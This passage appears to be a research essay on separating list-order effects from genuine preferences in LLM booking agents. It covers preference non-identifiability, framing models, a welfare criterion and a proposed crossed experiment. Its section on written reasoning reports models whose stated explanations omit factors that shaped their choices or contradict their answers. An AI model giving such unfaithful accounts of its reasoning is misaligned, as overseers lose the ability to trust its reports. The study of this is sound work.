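Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 copy human behavior described in a prompt. In one experiment, they told the models about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that people like Tenits better, because anyone would take the larger amount. The models still favored whichever currency people had chosen.

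In another experiment, the models read about people who had accepted or rejected a series of coin tosses. In some versions the people avoided losses, and in others they sought gains. The models' own decisions followed those of the people they had read about, and it made almost no difference whether the description covered 43 people or 10,583.

The models copied a human pattern described in a text even when the text called it a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave them summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Without a summary, GPT-4o weighted losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. This ratio rose to 1.79 after it read a summary that put the human ratio at 1.96, and was 1.04 after a summary that put the human ratio at 1.07. Qwen's ratio was also higher after the summary with the higher human figure, but the difference was much smaller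 (1.17 versus 1.05).

Part of this effect may come from the models following instructions. The prompt told them to answer using only the information provided, and a model that had just read about loss-averse people could reasonably take that to mean it should act like them. The currency and coin-toss experiments had no such instruction, so they are better evidence of copying.

All of these experiments put the human behavior in the prompt, and none compared choices with prices. They show that models can copy human behavior, but not that training text caused the reversals in the gamble experiment. The bets in that experiment closely resembled the famous ones, and its author suggests repeating it with less recognizable gambles. Copying would be a likely cause if the reversals then disappeared, but even if they remained, the models could have learned a more general habit from people, such as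 giving prizes more weight when naming a price.

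## How to tell order from values

An agent that always books the first hotel on a list may do so for any of three reasons. It may want that hotel because it is listed first. It may prefer B to A and A to C, but accept the first hotel that meets a very low threshold. Or it may book the first hotel without evaluating any of them. All three explanations predict the same booking from every list, so reshuffling the hotels can't show which is true.

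### What behavior leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into behavior, so it covers everything between wanting and doing, including search habits, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed behavior π if

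p(R) = π.

For any behavior π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function, because a planner can produce π whatever reward function it receives. The following five pairs of planner and reward function fit the agent that always books the first hotel.

| What the agent values | How it acts on those values |
|---|---|
| 1 for booking the first hotel, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest reward |
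| −1 for booking the first hotel, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Nothing: every booking is worth 0 | Books the first hotel regardless of rewards |
| A is worth 7, B 9 and C 4 | Takes the first hotel worth at least 4 |
| A is worth −7, B −9 and C −4 | Reverses every sign, then takes the first hotel worth at least 4 |

The choice between these pairs matters to anyone who wants to book the hotel the agent values most. That hotel is B according to the fourth row, C according to the fifth, and whichever comes first according to the first row. With two hotels and rewards between −1 and 1, booking either one could be 2 worse than booking the other, and hedging with a coin toss only reduces the worst average loss to 1.

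Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward produces the behavior and takes very little extra code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behavior itself. A few extra lines are also enough to construct pairs like those in the first three rows from the behavior, so these pairs are always among the simplest. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so a ranking and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

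These results depend on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also argue, informally, that any sensible account of a human being is more complex than the trivial ones because human biases are so intricate. A booking agent may be much less intricate, and the account in which it ignores the hotels may be both the simplest and the true one. But that kind of account would be among the simplest even for an agent that compared hotels carefully.

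Collecting more behavior doesn't solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Opening a page is an action, so search logs also count as behavior. The observer also needs an assumption about the agent's values or planner that can't be learned from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must share some of them, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

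We can reasonably assume that a booking agent doesn't value list positions for their own sake, because its developers trained it to be useful to customers. Researchers with access to the agent's internals can also test more than its behavior. If they altered its internal representation of hotel B's price and the booking changed, they could reject the explanation that it ignores the hotels.

Even when the form of the planner is known, values can be hard to recover. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, assumes that an agent chooses options with higher expected utility more often. A number α sets how strong this tendency is, from choosing at random when α is zero to almost always choosing the best option when α is large. In simulations with realistic numbers of choices, the data gave a good estimate of α but hardly narrowed down the agent's beliefs and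 utilities, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. For example, an agent that avoids a hotel beside a building site may think noise is likely, or may think it unlikely but mind it a great deal.

In Helzner's simulations, choices between gambles with stated probabilities reduced the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1% compared with the same number of ordinary choices. Such gambles should help, since the agent's beliefs play no part in them, and a better set might do more. Still, it seems easier to find out how consistently an agent pursues its aims than what those aims are.

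### Recording the order along with the choice

Choice theorists have proposed two ways to proceed despite this ambiguity. Salant and Rubinstein treat order as a frame and keep it in the data. The record then contains what the agent chose from each set of hotels under each frame, whereas an ordinary record omits the frame.

Calling order a frame assumes that it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, since that is how a frame is defined. This excludes the possibility that an agent wants the top hotel because it is at the top. Salant and Rubinstein warn against applying the idea too broadly, using the example of a matchmaker who chooses from the same group of men for two different women. Picking a different man for each woman isn't a framing effect, because the matches themselves are different. Similarly, an agent isn't inconsistent if it books different hotels for a guest in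 a wheelchair and a guest with a car. Order can also be relevant to the assessment if a booking site sorts hotels by quality, because a hotel's position on the page then provides information about the hotel.

When the assumption holds, recording the frame can separate what an agent prefers from what it looks at. In Salant and Rubinstein's model of limited attention, the frame is the number of options the agent considers. The agent goes through the options in a fixed order and chooses the best of those it has considered. Suppose an agent looks at A first, then C, then B, but prefers B to A and A to C.

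| Hotels on offer | Reads one page | Reads two pages | Reads three pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | – |
| A and C | A | A | – |
| B and C | C | B | – |
| A, B and C | A | A | B |

The agent's choices after reading one page reveal the order in which it looks at the options, and its choices after reading every page reveal its preferences. If the experimenter doesn't know how many pages the agent read, the record shows only that it always books A over C, and that its choice varies between A and B and between B and C. Another agent that looks at B, then A, then C, and prefers A to C and C to B, would leave the same record, even though it likes B least and the first agent likes B best.

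Evidence could also disprove the model, so it does more than redescribe the data. For example, if the model is right, adding a hotel that the agent would look at last won't change the agent's choice, as long as the agent reads the same number of pages.

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that the rankings an observer sees under different frames are distorted versions of one underlying ranking, and use a model of the distortion to infer the underlying one. They do this for the threshold rule and for small errors in judging the options. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, also argue that anyone who has to act on inconsistent choices should rely on a model of how the chooser makes them.

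The main objection is that there may be no underlying ranking to find. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize economists who treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and then try to reconstruct the preferences behind them. This approach assumes that people who choose inconsistently have consistent underlying preferences. The objection is at least as serious for a language model, which may construct its preferences as it answers. If a procedure always returns a ranking, its result can't show that the model had one before it was asked.

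A wrong model of how the agent evaluates options also gives a wrong ranking of its preferences. An analyst who assumes that the agent reads every page will take a booking of A as a preference for A over B, even if the agent never opened B's page.

### Accepting only what no frame contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid modeling the choice procedure. Roughly, they rank X above Y only if the chooser never picks Y when X is available, whatever the frame or the other options. They propose this as a guide to what is good for people, and they give weight to the choices themselves, without claiming that hidden objectives lie behind them. Someone who applies their criterion to study an AI system's values is therefore using it for a different purpose.

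One way to decide what counts as a frame is to imagine someone else taking over the decision and ask which features stay the same. The walk from hotel B to the venue takes five minutes whoever makes the booking, so it is a feature of the hotel. B's position on the agent's results page comes from how the agent made the decision, so it is part of the frame.

The next table applies the criterion to the agent that values A at 7, B at 9 and C at 4. In the first two columns of bookings, the agent goes down the list and books the first hotel it values at 6 or more. In the last column, the software makes it read every page, and it books the hotel it values most.

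| Hotels on offer | Listed A, B, C | Listed C, B, A | Reads every page first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | B |
| A and C | A | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | B |
| A, B and C | A | B | B |

The agent never books C when A or B is available, so the criterion ranks both above C. It leaves A and B unranked because the agent books each of them at least once when the other is available. The two list columns would look the same whether the agent valued A and B equally, couldn't compare them, or had a different ranking for each order, so the criterion doesn't distinguish between these cases.

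Under this criterion, the last column changes nothing, even though it seems to settle the matter in favor of B. Each new frame can introduce a contradiction, so more data can remove a ranking but never add one. Ranking B above A would require excluding the bookings of A.

Bernheim and Rangel allow a choice to be excluded when there is independent evidence that the chooser misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road, which does not show that they want to be hit by a car. For an agent, a log showing that it booked A without opening B's page could be such evidence. If the experimenter drops every booking made with a page unread, only the last column is certain to remain, and the criterion ranks B above A and A above C.

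The criterion's rankings can never form a cycle, provided the data include a choice from every set of options. If it ranked hotel A above B, B above C and C above A, the agent could not book anything from a list of all three, because each hotel would rank below one of the others. The agent described earlier, whose choices between pairs form a cycle, books whichever of the three comes last. Each hotel is therefore chosen in some order, so the criterion ranks none of them above another.

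The main objection to trusting only the choices that stay the same across contexts is that this often gives no answer where choices conflict. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, gives the example of a woman whose choice of snack depends on the circumstances. Under this approach, we have no view on which snack is better for her. It also gives no ranking for the agent that always books the first hotel, though that is at least reasonable, since many explanations fit the agent's choices.

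Noise makes the problem worse. A language model sampled at a high temperature will eventually choose almost anything, and a single stray booking of C is enough to rule out a ranking. So an experimenter would have to apply the criterion to the majority choice under each frame, which assumes that the exceptions are noise and don't come from a second ranking.

Agreement across frames can also be misleading. If an agent always misreads C's price as the price of two nights, it may book C in every order, and the criterion will rank C first unless someone discovers the error. But the criterion doesn't need a hidden ranking, so it is less vulnerable to the objection that no such ranking exists. Thoma (2020) argues that it survives Sugden's criticism of hidden preferences, given a suitable account of why economists should defer to choices at all.

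### Four kinds of further evidence

An experimenter can rule out many planners by changing how the agent searches, as long as they assume something about how the change relates to the agent's values.

Randomizing the order of the results shows whether page order affects the booking. Position is then unrelated to quality, but an agent that hasn't been told this may still treat a high position as a sign of quality. Telling the agent that the order is random helps test for this. If the order effect shrinks, the agent was probably inferring quality from position. If it doesn't, the agent may have ignored the statement, or it may have accepted it but been unable to correct for position.

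A log of the pages the agent opened shows which hotels it could compare in full. It doesn't prove that the agent knew nothing important about the others, because snippets can reveal what is on unopened pages, as they did in Xiao and Yu's experiment. The results page should therefore show only the hotels' names. The log also doesn't prove that the agent took in what it opened, since some of Xiao and Yu's agents opened the opposing evidence and still gave the wrong answer.

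If the agent has to open every page before it books, ignorance of the other hotels can't explain its choice. If the order effect then disappears, the earlier reversals probably came from stopping the search too soon. This inference assumes that extra reading informs the agent without changing what it wants, and that the agent then picks the best hotel it has read about, which is why full inspection reveals preferences in Salant and Rubinstein's model. An agent that gives a bonus to the first hotel it reads about will still show an order effect, so the experimenter should also randomize the reading order.

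It is better to use software to make an agent read both sides than to ask it to. Xiao and Yu tried an instruction to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. This barely changed Qwen3-Next's accuracy, but telling the model to search for evidence against its leading answer raised accuracy by 23 points. An agent can obey the first instruction without reading both sides, because it has no source to open for a candidate it hasn't come across.

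Changing the cost of continuing tests whether the agent stops early to save effort. In the earlier example, where each page was equally likely to reveal a hotel worth 4, 7 or 9, Weitzman's rule makes an exact prediction:

| Cost of opening a page | Which hotel the agent books |
|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | B |
| Between 2/3 and 8/3 | Whichever of A and B it opens first |
| Above 8/3 | The first hotel it opens, even C |

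If the order effect appears and disappears at roughly these costs, a change in values would not easily explain it, because an agent that has read everything and favors the first hotel shouldn't respond to the cost of opening pages.

The test assumes that the agent understands the cost and cares about it. This may not be true, since most of the models in Cook and colleagues' job-offer study did not respond to the worker's daily chance of dying. If an order effect stays the same at every cost, the agent may have a habit of stopping early regardless of cost.

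### Written reasoning as evidence

What the model wrote before it answered may not be enough to show how it compared the hotels, even if it wrote that a short walk was worth an extra $30.

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons for caution about models' explanations of their choices. GPT-4.1 left gender out of its explanation of Kate's choice, and Tak and colleagues' Qwen model concluded "Indifferent" in its reasoning but answered with the $30. The models in Yamin and colleagues' study were often poor at describing their own objectives. Xiao and Yu also cite a 2026 paper by Li, Krishnan and Padman on reasoning models under pressure, whose title, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, describes a similar split between the reasoning and the answer.

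GPT-4.1 gave its explanation after it had chosen, so the explanation can't have influenced the choice. Reasoning written before the answer may well affect the booking, because the model produces its answer from text that includes that reasoning. But the reasoning can still leave out something that affected the booking more.

An order effect can also produce reasoning that looks like evidence of different values. Suppose a model writes that price matters most and books hotel A when it sees A first, but writes that walking time matters most and books hotel B when it sees B first. Someone who read both answers without knowing about the swap would conclude that the model's priorities had changed. In a sense they did, if the stated reasons determined the booking. But the reversal would still be an order effect, because the order of the list determined the reasons. The model may also have settled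 on the first hotel at the start and then written reasons to support it.

An experimenter can test whether a stated reason affects a model's choice by changing the reason and letting the model continue from there. If the model wrote that A is $30 cheaper, the experimenter can change $30 to $3 and see whether the model still books A. If it always does, that sentence probably had little influence. The test works only if the model doesn't detect the discrepancy and go back to the original prices, which are still in the prompt.

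Researchers can use logs to check what a model writes about its search, but not what it writes about how it weighed the results. In one run that Xiao and Yu publish, Haiku 4.5 opened one document for each candidate, wrote that the sources conflicted, and declined to choose. The log confirms that the model opened both documents, but no log could confirm a statement that it found them equally convincing.

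A model's written reasoning is most useful as a source of hypotheses. If the model keeps mentioning walking time, the experimenter can vary the walking time and see whether the model's choices change. If the model doesn't mention the position of the options, that is very weak evidence that position had no effect.

### An experiment that crosses the explanations

Each experiment described so far varies only part of what is needed. Ford and colleagues' test of prices involved no search, and Xiao and Yu's searching agents usually had less evidence than the models given a full prompt. A better test would use the same hotels and descriptions in every condition.

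The experiment would vary three things:

- **Order:** A comes before B, or B comes before A.
- **Response format:** the agent books a hotel, or names the most that the guest should pay for each one.
- **Display:** the agent searches and stops when it likes, searches but has to read every page in an assigned order, or sees all the descriptions in one prompt.

The second kind of search is meant to separate the effects of searching from the effects of missing information. If order matters in a free search but not when the agent has to read every page, unread pages are the likely cause. If it matters in both kinds of search but not in the single prompt, the cause seems to be receiving the descriptions one at a time.

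Together these make twelve conditions. The experimenter would run each one many times at a temperature above zero, because a single answer at temperature zero can hide a preference. Each condition would need about 390 runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60% in B's share of bookings at the usual 5% significance level. The experiment should also include many pairs of hotels, since the results for one pair might depend on something peculiar to it.

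In the price format, the experimenter subtracts the listed prices to see which hotel ranks higher, as Ford and colleagues did. Choices and prices are best compared when one prompt contains all the information about the hotels. If the agent searches freely, having to price both hotels gives it a reason to open both pages, so a difference between the formats could come from how much it read.

The next table shows what each explanation predicts for two hotels of fairly similar value. The middle columns show how swapping A and B affects bookings.

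| Explanation | Free search | Every page read, in an assigned order | Everything in one prompt | Choices compared with prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, search stops early | Booking changes | No change | No change | Agree |
| One ranking, bonus for the first option | Booking changes | Booking changes | Booking changes | Agree after averaging over both orders |
| Tie or incomparable hotels, first option as the default | Booking changes | Booking changes | Booking changes | Prices show no stable favorite |
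| A different ranking for each response format | No change | No change | No change | Favor different hotels in both orders |
| Several rankings, one drawn at random each time | Same split | Same split | Same split | Similar splits |
| No ranking until the agent answers | May change | May change | May change | May disagree |
| One ranking that guides the search | No change, favorite opened first | No change | No change | Agree |

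The predictions assume that the agent uses one of these procedures and that it stops early only to save effort. An agent that reads every page but still takes the first good-enough hotel would look like one with a bonus for the first option. Changing the hotels' values could distinguish these two agents, because a threshold depends on how good the first hotel is, while a bonus depends on the gap between the two hotels. The small discount described earlier can help distinguish a bonus from a tie. The explanation in the sixth row fits almost any result, so no single result supports it much. It is most plausible if the other explanations fail and the answers still vary with small changes in the prompt.

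In the last row, the agent opens B first because it already favors B. It repeatedly books the hotel it opens first, so it can be mistaken for an agent that takes the first acceptable hotel. But swapping the results on the page has no effect, because the agent looks for B wherever it appears.

Order and values are even harder to tell apart when the values can change too. Suppose an agent books hotel B when the results page starts with a map and hotel A when it starts with a price chart, and in both cases it books the first hotel it opens. The map may only draw the agent's attention to B, so that it finds B first and stops. Or the map may make the agent care more about walking time, so that it looks for B because it prefers B. In a free search, both explanations can fit the same logs and bookings.

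An experimenter can separate order from values by assigning the reading order. The experimenter shows the agent the map or the price chart as before, but has the software open both hotels' pages in random order before the agent books. If the map only drew attention to B, the agent should now book the same hotel with the map as with the chart. If the map changed what the agent cares about, the agent should still book B with the map and A with the chart, whichever page comes first. The second result would be good evidence of different values, provided that the hotels' pages include everything the map told the agent about them.
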